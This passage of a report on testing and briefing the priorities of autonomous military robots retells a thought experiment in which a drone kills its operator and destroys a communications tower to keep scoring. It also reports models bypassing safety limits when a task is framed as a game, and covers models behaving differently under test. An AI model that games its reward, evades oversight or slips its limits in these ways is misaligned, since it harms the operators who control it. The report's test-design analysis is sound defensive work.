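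In explaining their answers, one cadet wrote that the robot "does not know moral correctness", and another wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Nearly half of the cadets with a robot adviser changed their answers, though these two may not have been among them. No more than 8% of explanations at any stage amounted to saying that the cadet was following the adviser. Most of the others gave the cadet's own reasons, such as the number of lives saved.

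A commander therefore can't assume that a sceptical soldier will resist the robot's priorities. Tossell and colleagues recommend showing the trade-off and the competing values alongside the advice. If there is a 10% chance that a gunman is behind a door, the screen could read "Go in now: saves 15 seconds, 1 in 50 risk of death" instead of just "Go in".

### Whether to tell soldiers at all

*Trust and moral trade-offs in human-robot teams (HRTs)* (Hennekens, 2022), a thesis by one of Kox's co-authors on a similar experiment, advises care in being open about decisions that trade one person's safety for a greater good. A commander could have good reasons to take that advice. In the building search, the software recommended armour at eight dangerous buildings, each with an 8% risk of death for a soldier who went in without it. If this openness made the soldier distrust the software and ignore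 its advice at two of them, he would have about a 15% chance of dying there. He may also tell others what makes the robot turn back, and an enemy who learns this can exploit it.

Not telling soldiers what the robot will put first can also do harm. Suppose the soldier on the blood run can cross open ground, where a drone has a 10% chance of wounding him, or take a slower path through trees, where the chance is 6%. As before, a wounded soldier has a 5% chance of dying if the robot carries him back at once and a 30% chance if it continues the mission.

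| What the robot does if he is wounded | Risk of death in the open | Risk of death through the trees | What the trees save him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries him back | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.2 points |
| Goes on | 3% | 1.8% | 1.2 points |

The path through the trees is worth six times as much to the soldier if the robot will continue the mission instead of rescuing him. If he wrongly expects a rescue, he will underestimate this benefit and may reasonably decide that it is not worth the delay. He will make the same mistake when deciding how many bandages to carry and whether to ask for a second soldier.

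The commander should tell soldiers whether the robot will put the mission or their survival first. Keeping this secret preserves their trust only until the robot first leaves somebody behind, when the whole unit will find out. The commander needs to learn before the mission whether soldiers would refuse to work with the robot if they understood its settings. If they would, either the settings are wrong or he has not given a good enough reason for them.

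Knowing the robot's priorities can also make some of its advice more convincing. If a robot set to favour speed advises waiting for armour, the danger must be high enough to outweigh that priority. A soldier who knows this has good reason to follow the robot's warnings, even if he questions its advice to go in. A soldier who simply distrusted the robot would discount both kinds of advice.

The worry that the enemy could exploit what soldiers are told justifies withholding some details. The soldier needs to know that the robot will leave him, but not the exact sensor reading at which it turns back from a drone.

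### What to say before the mission

The commander should give the briefing himself, because he approved the settings and can explain them. *The Social Triad Model* describes research in which people shifted blame for a robot's error to its owner, but did not shift blame for a human's error to that person's manager. Soldiers will probably hold the commander responsible for the robot's actions anyway.

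For the blood run, he might say:

> The robot is carrying blood for twenty wounded. If a drone hits you on the way out, the robot will keep going. It will record where you are and pick you up on its way back, probably in about an hour. Don't wait for it on the road. Get under cover, use your own medical kit and turn on your beacon. Corporal Lane is going with you because the robot won't stop. If it loses its signal, it will follow the planned route. It will risk itself to deliver the blood, but it won't shield you. Once somebody is on the stretcher, getting him home alive comes first, even if that takes longer. Brigade is looking for a second robot to carry blood. If one sets off, I'll change the setting on yours, and your handset will buzz and read "WILL CARRY YOU BACK". Until you see that, assume it will keep going. I chose these settings, within the limits brigade gave me. Now tell me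 what you'll do if a drone hits you at the bridge.

The briefing describes the robot's actions because a soldier told only "mission first" would have to guess what the robot will do when he is lying on the road. It also gives him a safe assumption to make if the handset fails. The last question matters most because if the soldier answers that he will wait for the robot, the commander can correct the misunderstanding in time.

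Telling the soldier also changed the plan, so he now has a companion and a beacon. These should bring his risk below the 30% he would face alone. If no second soldier is available, the commander may want to reconsider the robot's priorities.

One briefing at the start of a tour is not enough. *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems* notes that people often keep trusting a system after they see evidence that they shouldn't. A soldier who has worked for weeks with a robot set to carry him back may remember those weeks better than one sentence that morning telling him the setting has changed. Before his first mission with the robot set to put the mission first, he should lie down on a training road and watch it drive past him.

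### What to display when a setting changes

The Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) describes a robot's transparency as its ability to convey its intent, reasoning and plans. A soldier under fire has little time to read the reasoning, so the display should first show what the robot will now do differently, then who changed the setting and when the change expires, and leave the reasoning for him to read later.

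Suppose the convoy comes under fire during the building search and the commander raises the threshold for armour from 10% to 12.5%. A soldier at a door needs to know where he has lost protection, so the alert should read "No armour at buildings 14 and 22. Captain Reed, until 16:00" rather than "Threshold 12.5%", which would mean little to him. If no remaining building has a reading between the two figures, the change doesn't affect him and can go into the log without an alert. If he often received alerts that required no action, he would learn to ignore them and miss one that did.

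A change in the robot's priorities that adds protection can take effect at once, because a soldier who misses the message is only safer than he thinks. But a change that removes protection should normally wait until he acknowledges it, because otherwise he could step out behind a robot that has just stopped shielding him.

This rule fails when the soldier can't answer. If he is unconscious and the robot has just received a warning for a battalion of 600, the commander may need to send the robot on without an acknowledgement. The software should allow this and record it. The robot should also announce the change with a loud voice message or a light, since the soldier's handset may have lost its signal or been damaged by the blast that hit him.

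### What to explain after harm

A designer who wanted only to keep trust high could misapply the findings of Kox and colleagues by programming the robot to blame every injury on a weak sensor. That would be a lie whenever the robot had followed its settings, and it would hide from the soldier whether the robot will do the same again, which is what he most needs to know.

The robot should first explain what the soldier has to do next. After the explosion on the simulated patrol, a more useful message would have been "Sensor may miss explosives. Stop here." If the robot had chosen a dangerous route to save time, it could report "Fast route, higher mine risk. Safe route adds 20 minutes" and, if the commander had left the choice to the soldier, wait for his decision.

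It often takes longer to establish why a soldier was hurt. Suppose the software estimates the risk at 8%, below the 10% threshold, and advises a soldier to go in, and a gunman shoots him. If that estimate was sound, he was hurt by a risk his commander had accepted. If the drone couldn't see through the walls and the true risk was 40%, he was hurt because of an error. The robot can't tell at the door which of these happened, so it should report the estimate and the threshold and leave the cause to the investigation.

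Afterwards, the commander should explain any choice in person, including who made it, what it was meant to achieve and whether the setting will stay. He can apologise for the harm without calling the choice a mistake. In *The effect of social-cognitive recovery strategies on likability, capability and trust*, a robot that simply apologised for a mistake became more likeable and people were more willing to use it, though they thought it less capable than a robot that responded differently. That study concerned social robots that made mistakes, and it is unknown whether an apology for a deliberate choice would restore soldiers' belief that anyone cares about their welfare. Soldiers may reasonably care more about whether the setting changes than about an apology.

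### How failure appears

Soldiers who misunderstand or reject a robot's priorities may ignore it, switch it off or count on help that it won't give.

The usual measure of whether soldiers ignore advice is how often they agree with it, but this can mislead badly. In the search of 40 buildings, the weighted-sum software recommended armour at the eight dangerous buildings and going straight in at the other 32. One soldier follows this advice but also sends armour to the 12 doubtful buildings, which is a better use of the robot than following the software exactly. He agrees with the software at 28 buildings and has a 0.8% chance of dying. Another soldier never waits for armour. He agrees at 32 buildings, and his chance of dying is about 55%. A commander should therefore count rejected warnings separately from rejected advice to go in.

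Soldiers may switch a robot off because it interrupts too much, as some pilots do with warning systems, or because they expect it to abandon them. A squad that always steers the robot by remote control to keep the software from deciding anything is harder to notice than one that leaves it in the truck on every mission. The remedy depends on the soldiers' reason, so somebody has to ask them. Fewer alerts won't help soldiers who fear that the robot will leave them, and a new briefing won't help soldiers who can't hear each other over its alarms.

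The hardest failure to see is soldiers relying on protection that doesn't exist, because nothing looks wrong until somebody gets hurt. On exercises, a commander can watch for soldiers who leave medical kits behind to save weight, lie in the road when they play the casualty, or walk close behind an armoured robot that will drive off to the next building. If they still do this after answering his questions correctly, another briefing probably won't change what they do under fire. He should then change the robot's setting to match what they expect, or send another soldier to give the help that the robot won't.

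## Testing the priorities before deployment

Ordinary trials give a commander little basis for promising a soldier that the robot will carry him home, because on most runs nothing goes wrong and the robot never has to choose between the mission, its partner and itself. To test the robot's priorities, a team has to force that choice many times and know beforehand which choice is right.

### Write down the right choice first

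Before testing the robot, engineers list the conflicts it may face, and the commander accountable for the operation writes down the choice he expects in each and signs the list. Without that list, a tester who watches the robot leave a wounded soldier can nearly always think of a reason why it was right to go, so the test would rarely expose a bad choice.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests how language models behave in a simulated military crisis, notes that military planning rarely has a single correct answer. That is true of the moral question, but the signed list only has to record what this commander wants from this robot. The list also shows anyone who disagrees with him exactly what to object to.

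Test software can work out the priorities itself, which helps because no person can judge thousands of simulated runs one by one, but the result can depend on how it calculates them. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) propose deriving the weights from how much each measure varies between simulated situations. They tried three versions on made-up scores for an armed robot in two scenarios, using two measures: force protection, which stood for the military reason to fire, and proportionality. Two versions rated the first scenario better for using the robot, by 9.94 to 8.92 and by 9.5 to 9.0. The third rated the second scenario higher, by 9.86 to 4.77. It gave proportionality 93% of the weight, only because an expert's advance estimates differed more from the simulated figures for proportionality than for force protection.

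By the researchers' reasoning, casualties should also count for less if they are high in every scenario, because they then do little to distinguish the options. A commander choosing between two equally deadly plans can reasonably decide on other grounds. But if he is deciding whether to use the robot at all, the deaths are the main result. Akay and colleagues themselves conclude that human judgement has to enter the process. It is safest to write that judgement down before the first run.

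The commander also has to understand what he is signing. DVIDS's *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) describes training software at West Point, the US Army's academy, that scores cadets' decisions about when to delegate tasks to autonomous weapons. Its designers believe that using a weapon responsibly includes knowing its capabilities and limitations. A test team could check the commander's knowledge with little effort by asking him to predict what the robot will do in ten cases where its priorities conflict, before he sees the results. If he gets several wrong, he does not yet know the robot well enough to brief anyone about it.

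### Thirty-six conflicts

The second step is to build scenarios in which the goals conflict. Take the soldier whom a drone has wounded three kilometres short of the destination, and vary four things:

- The mission is to photograph a road that another patrol will photograph tomorrow, to deliver blood when a second robot is twenty minutes behind, or to warn a battalion about an ambush. Going on saves no lives, about 0.1 of a life or about 20 lives on average.
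- Leaving the soldier until later adds 2, 25 or 60 percentage points to his chance of dying.
- The robot's motor is sound, or it has damage that will let it finish either journey but ruin it afterwards.
- The radio link works, or it does not.

That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations, or cells. For the cells with a sound motor and no radio, a commander who is willing to add up lives across people might sign this:

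| Mission | Leaving him adds 2 points | Leaving him adds 25 points | Leaving him adds 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Carry him back | Carry him back | Carry him back |
| Blood, second robot close behind | Go on | Carry him back | Carry him back |
| Warning to the battalion | Go on | Go on | Go on |

A robot that ignores the soldier's danger and goes on only when it has the warning would get eight of these nine cells right, so a high overall pass rate is weak evidence that a robot weighs the danger correctly. Runs are most informative near the point where the right answer changes, which is 10 points for the blood. Testers should add runs at 8 and 12 points, where a slightly wrong weight would show.

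The cells with a damaged motor test for self-preservation. If a spare robot is ready at base, the right choice is the same whether or not the trip ruins this one, so the robot's choice in each of these cells should match its choice in the matching cell with an undamaged motor. A robot that parks at the roadside to save its motor is following a priority nobody approved. If there is no spare, the commander may want different answers, and he has to write them down separately.

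A working radio link changes the correct answer in six cells. If the link reaches someone who can pass the warning on, the robot should transmit the warning and carry the soldier home. An engineer who copied the answers from the cells without radio would mark the robot correct for needlessly abandoning the soldier. In the other cells with a working link, the robot should report the casualty, give the commander a fixed time to change its instructions, and then follow the signed answer.

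Thirty-six cells still leave out many situations, such as civilians on the road, a second casualty, or a soldier who waves the robot on. If the software uses a risk cap, the tests also need a case where every available option exceeds it.

### Simulation first

The third step is to run the tests, starting in simulation, where a wrong choice hurts nobody and a computer can repeat the tests overnight. The largest public effort of this kind comes from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. In December 2024 it announced seven contracts under a programme named after Isaac Asimov, to measure how ethically difficult a situation is for an autonomous weapon and how ready the weapon is to handle it. DARPA (2024) quotes the programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis: "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". DARPA's *ASIMOV* describes following the commander's intent as key to the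 work, and says the programme will demonstrate its benchmarks virtually.

One contract, worth $3.9 million, went to a team led by the software company Kitware, according to Kitware (2024). Researchers from Kitware and several of its partners then built a benchmark with DARPA funding, described in *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026). They broke five official principles for military AI down into 135 things a computer can observe in a simulation, such as whether a drone detects a particular vehicle. They then tested a small drone that searched for and reported targets such as a mobile radar. Its 215 simulated missions differed in the direction of approach, how well the targets were hidden, and how many civilians were present and how close they were.

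The drone recognised objects well and usually accomplished its mission. But it often marked targets near bystanders when it should have held back, even in easy conditions, and the researchers concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be. It would have passed a trial that measured only mission success. The tests concerned civilians rather than a partner, but a team could add a wounded soldier to the same kind of simulation.

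The benchmark's score can rise when a drone does worse, so it needs to be read alongside the "confidence" figure. The score measures the difficulty of what the drone achieved, and the confidence figure measures how often it succeeded. In the researchers' worked example, a drone succeeds at an easy task (difficulty 30) and a hard one (80), and scores 30, the lower of the two. On the next run it fails the easy task, and its score rises to 80 because only successes count. Its confidence falls to 50%, but an official who saw only the score would think the drone had improved.

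Diller and colleagues acknowledge that simulation cannot measure some things, such as whether a hardware kill switch works or how well the machine withstands physical tampering. They also found that the breakdown into observable behaviour took a lot of work, so a programme's staff may be tempted to reuse one written for a different robot.

### Then hardware and soldiers

Testers next run the real robot on a closed course with dummies. They can check whether its stretcher sensor can distinguish a casualty from cargo, whether it detects that a jammer has cut its link, and whether it can turn round in mud with a casualty aboard. They cannot repeat every simulated run, so they should choose a few from each cell and check whether the robot behaves as the simulation predicted. If it does not, they should give the simulated results for that cell little weight until somebody finds out why.

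Soldiers join the tests last, because they do things the engineers didn't anticipate. Heidi Segars and Ericka Rovira, writing for the Modern War Institute, describe a study in which researchers gave 357 West Point cadets a four-legged robot called Spot during summer field training. About three in four had never used a robot in training, and the researchers had only a couple of minutes to explain Spot.

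Some platoons had to raid a group of buildings. Many were sceptical of Spot, and some left it behind. Others sent it ahead to look at the objective and then to clear rooms. It walked through an area with a trip mine that would otherwise have caused a simulated casualty. Other cadets had to travel a long way through thick woodland to attack a vehicle. They found Spot too loud and slower than they were, and eventually abandoned it.

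A researcher steered Spot by remote control throughout, while the cadets gave it spoken orders as if it were acting by itself. The exercises are therefore good evidence about when soldiers will use a robot, but they provide none about a robot's priorities, because a person sent Spot ahead whenever it went first into danger. An exercise meant to test priorities has to leave the robot's own software in control, with a safety operator who can stop it and a log of every stop.

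The cadets' behaviour still matters to such a test. A platoon that has given up on its robot may leave it at the landing zone, and so never see it fail. If the testers count only the runs in which the robot took part, their report will omit those soldiers.

### Whether soldiers agree is a separate matter

DARPA's other programme on this subject, In the Moment, concerns battlefield triage, the sorting of casualties by urgency. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes the programme's aim as software that shares the decision-making attributes of trusted people. The researchers wanted to know whether medics would hand decisions to software that decided as they would.

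In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues studied 64 military medical staff. They measured how far each person put their own safety first when triage became dangerous, favoured casualties from their own unit, considered whether a patient was to blame for the situation, and was willing to leave a patient to search for others. They then showed each participant software decisions that matched that person's priorities to varying degrees.

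A closer match went with more trust, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so the closeness of the match accounted for about 5% of the differences in trust. In forced choices between the matching software and an unadjusted version, participants picked the match 85% of the time. That equals the programme's second-phase goal, which Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* gives as an improvement from 60% to 85%. However, a forced choice cannot show whether a medic would have preferred to delegate to neither.

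A British trial in October 2025 used the same tools. Participants learned only afterwards that the "medic" whose decisions they had judged was an AI, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* by Dstl, the UK's defence laboratory. Hiding this was sensible, since their opinions about AI in general could otherwise have outweighed the effect of its priorities on their judgments. Dstl's account gives no results.

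The American figures are encouraging about whether medics will use the software, but they don't show that its priorities are right. A medic who always favours his own unit would presumably like software that does the same. A test team should record whether soldiers accept the robot's choices, but it should also compare those choices with the signed list.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose the robot chooses wrongly in a proportion p of the runs in one cell. The chance that it gets through n independent runs without a single failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record one time in twenty, a tester solves

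(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Three hundred runs without a failure in one cell therefore support a claim that the robot fails less than 1% of the time in that cell. All 36 cells need 36 × 300 = 10,800 runs. At 20 minutes per run, these would take one real robot 450 eight-hour days, so most have to be simulated.

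A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a tester would need about 475 runs to support the same claim. Altunkaya and Özkol's ground collision system failed once in 850 simulated dives, a rate of 0.12%, but that result only supports a claim that the true rate is below about 0.56%.

Spreading the runs across many cells weakens the evidence much more. If a contractor runs 300 tests across the whole grid, each cell gets about eight, and a robot that chooses wrongly 30% of the time in one cell has about a 6% chance of passing all eight. The 215 drone missions covered 12 levels of difficulty, or about 18 missions per level. Even if a drone made no errors in 18 missions, its failure rate could still be 15%. The missions were enough to detect a drone that often ignored bystanders, but not to rule out occasional failures.

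Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on how often the conflict arises. If one in 100 of the 31,398 robot missions that Ukraine counted for October 2026 had involved the conflict, that rate would have meant about three wrong choices that month. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, the team would need 3,000 runs per cell without a failure.

The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the situations the robot will meet. If the software always does the same thing with the same inputs, 300 identical runs provide no more evidence than one. If the robot loses track of its partner whenever there is smoke, and none of the 300 runs includes smoke, the tests will miss the problem and the robot may fail every time the enemy uses smoke. An enemy will look for the conditions in which the robot behaves badly and create them, so no number of runs without a failure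 gives an upper bound on the failures he can cause.

### Wrong perception or wrong priority

The fourth step is to find out why the robot failed. If it drives past a wounded soldier, it may have mistaken him for a pile of clothing, or it may have recognised him and given his survival too little weight. A recognition error needs a better camera or a better-trained vision model. Raising the weight on the soldier's survival to compensate would make the robot too cautious whenever it recognises things correctly.

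Testers can separate the two by rerunning the failure with correct data in place of the sensor readings. The simulation that Diller and colleagues used allows this because it can replace the drone's vision with perfect information, or with information that testers have degraded by a chosen amount.

| With its own sensors | With correct data | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong choice | Right choice | Perception |
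| Wrong choice | Wrong choice | The priority, or the calculation that applies it |
| Right choice | Wrong choice | A wrong priority that a sensor error has hidden |

The case in the last row is easy to miss because testers don't usually investigate successes. A drone that gives far too little weight to its partner's life can still protect the partner if it also exaggerates every danger. The low weight then goes unnoticed until an engineer fixes the exaggeration. Testers should also rerun a sample of the successes.

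A robot that chooses correctly with perfect data may still be unfit to use, because it will never have perfect data in the field. Testers can degrade the data gradually until the robot starts choosing wrongly, then compare the data at that point with what the robot would get on an ordinary rainy night.

Sensors are only one source of false information. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, examined the Patriot shootdown, in which software mistook a British aircraft for a missile. He used a method developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, in which an accident can happen without any part breaking, often because the person or machine in control has an inaccurate model of the situation. A robot's model depends on its map, the last message from headquarters and the number of spare robots entered that morning, as well as its sensors. Testers can correct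 these inputs one at a time and see which correction changes the robot's choice.

### A drone that attacks its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London a story that is useful for practising how to diagnose what went wrong. In the story, a drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites and earned points for each one, but a human operator made the final decision on each strike. When the operator refused permission for a strike, the drone killed the operator for keeping it from earning points. After its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to stop it.

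Newspapers reported this as a real simulation. Hamilton then said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment, and the Air Force denied running any such test. The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone has behaved, but the error it describes is realistic. Would better sensors, a larger penalty or a different score have prevented it?

Better sensors would have changed nothing, because the drone identified the sites, the operator and the tower correctly. Suppose the drone can score 10 points for each of ten sites and the operator refuses three. A drone that obeys scores 70, and one that kills the operator scores 100. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator reduces that 100 to 50, which is less than the drone would score by obeying. But a drone that destroys the tower still scores 100, however large the penalty for killing the operator.

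The specification is wrong because it awards points for every site destroyed, although the commander wanted only approved sites destroyed. If only approved sites earn points, a drone that silences its operator earns none, because nobody can approve a strike. A constraint should also forbid attacks on the drone's own side, whatever the score. Even then, the drone could earn points by exaggerating its certainty to get a doubtful site approved, so testers would have to check its reports against what is actually at the site.

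A team could have found the original fault with one extra scenario, in which the operator refuses and the drone can disable either the operator or the link. The commander would expect the drone to hold fire and lose the points. Trials in which the operator always approves would never reveal the problem.

### Robots run by language models

Some experimental robots use a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, to turn an order into a plan. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, built a set of written dilemmas for such models, with conflicting goals like those in Asimov's "Runaround". Another model wrote the questions. Some ask for a yes or no about an invented situation, and others are multiple-choice questions based on science fiction. (The set is also called ASIMOV, but it is separate from DARPA's programme.)

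Written questions are easy to run and can identify a model that gives the wrong answer. A right answer is weaker evidence than a wrong one, because the model may have read the scenario during training, and a model that writes "stay with the casualty" may still command the motors to drive on. The more important test presents the same conflict while the model is connected to the robot's controls, at least in simulation.

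There is some evidence that presenting a task differently can change what these models do. According to Minval Politika's *Нейросети научились выбирать цели для убийства*, an Azerbaijani news report from November 2026, the American start-up Vals AI had leading models pick targets from drone and satellite images in simulated operations. The models often chose civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers. Describing the task as a computer game was enough to get round their safety limits. The report is second-hand and brief, so its details need checking against the original study.

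If the finding holds, it is a problem for testers, because a simulation looks much like a computer game. A model that can recognise a test may behave better or worse there than in the field. Its test runs would then not be representative of its behaviour in combat, and 300 runs without a failure would no longer support a failure rate below 1%. Testers can remove obvious clues such as round numbers and repeated street names, feed the model recordings from real missions, and add some unannounced conflicts between priorities to ordinary exercises. If the model chooses differently in announced and unannounced runs, testers should count only the unannounced runs. Even if it chooses the same way in both, the tests may still contain a clue that nobody has noticed.

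### After every change, test again

The fifth step is to repeat the tests whenever the software or the threat changes. A new enemy tactic, such as leaving heated dummies beside the road, can change the robot's choices even without a software update. Simulated runs are easy enough to repeat in full after any update, and the hardware runs can focus on the cells where the simulated choices changed.

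The count of clean runs has to restart after each repair. If the robot fails on run 290 and an engineer corrects the fault, the 289 earlier runs no longer count, because they tested a different program. The team also has to record every attempt, because a robot with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If the team makes small changes that do not really help and tries again each time, it has about an even chance of getting one clean set within 14 attempts. Keeping some scenarios secret from the developers also helps, since otherwise they may unintentionally tune the robot to the test.

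American guidance covers when to test in more detail than what counts as a pass. Directive 3000.09 includes a retesting rule, DoD Manual 5000.101 (December 2024) covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and a Pentagon guidebook from February 2025 covers testing during development. Neither the manual nor the guidebook appears to set a pass mark for how a robot treats its partner. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) proposes something closer to a pass mark. Testers would put the system through many scenarios and fail it if it ever produced a forbidden action, and nobody would deploy it until commanders were satisfied that it pursued the right goals in the right way. This standard needs to specify the number of runs, because a system could pass after too few runs to reveal a forbidden action.

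The policy behind the guidance is also changing. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) said that a Pentagon memo of January 2026 had apparently dropped the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. However, Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty to ban and regulate autonomous weapons, and an April article by DVIDS, the military's news service, still described that judgement as required by US policy. A programme that starts testing now should write its own pass marks into the contract, where a change of policy is less likely to remove them.

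### Signs of inadequate testing

An official who receives a finished test report can spot several faults without rerunning anything:

- The commander signed the expected choices after the first runs, so the team may have fitted them to what the robot did.
- The report gives one pass rate for the whole grid. A figure of 97% could mean a few scattered failures, or a robot that fails every time in one cell of the 36.
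- It lists no failures at all. Development nearly always produces some, so somebody has probably left out the early attempts.
- It blames every failure on the sensors, but nobody reran them with correct data.
- The software version in the report is older than the one on the robot.
- The soldiers in the exercises had helped to develop the robot and already knew what it would do.
- In every run the radio either worked perfectly or was off from the start. Real links fail halfway through a message.

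Any of these is a good reason to ask for the logs of individual runs. If the testers cannot produce them, the commander should assume when planning the operation that the robot will leave a wounded soldier behind.
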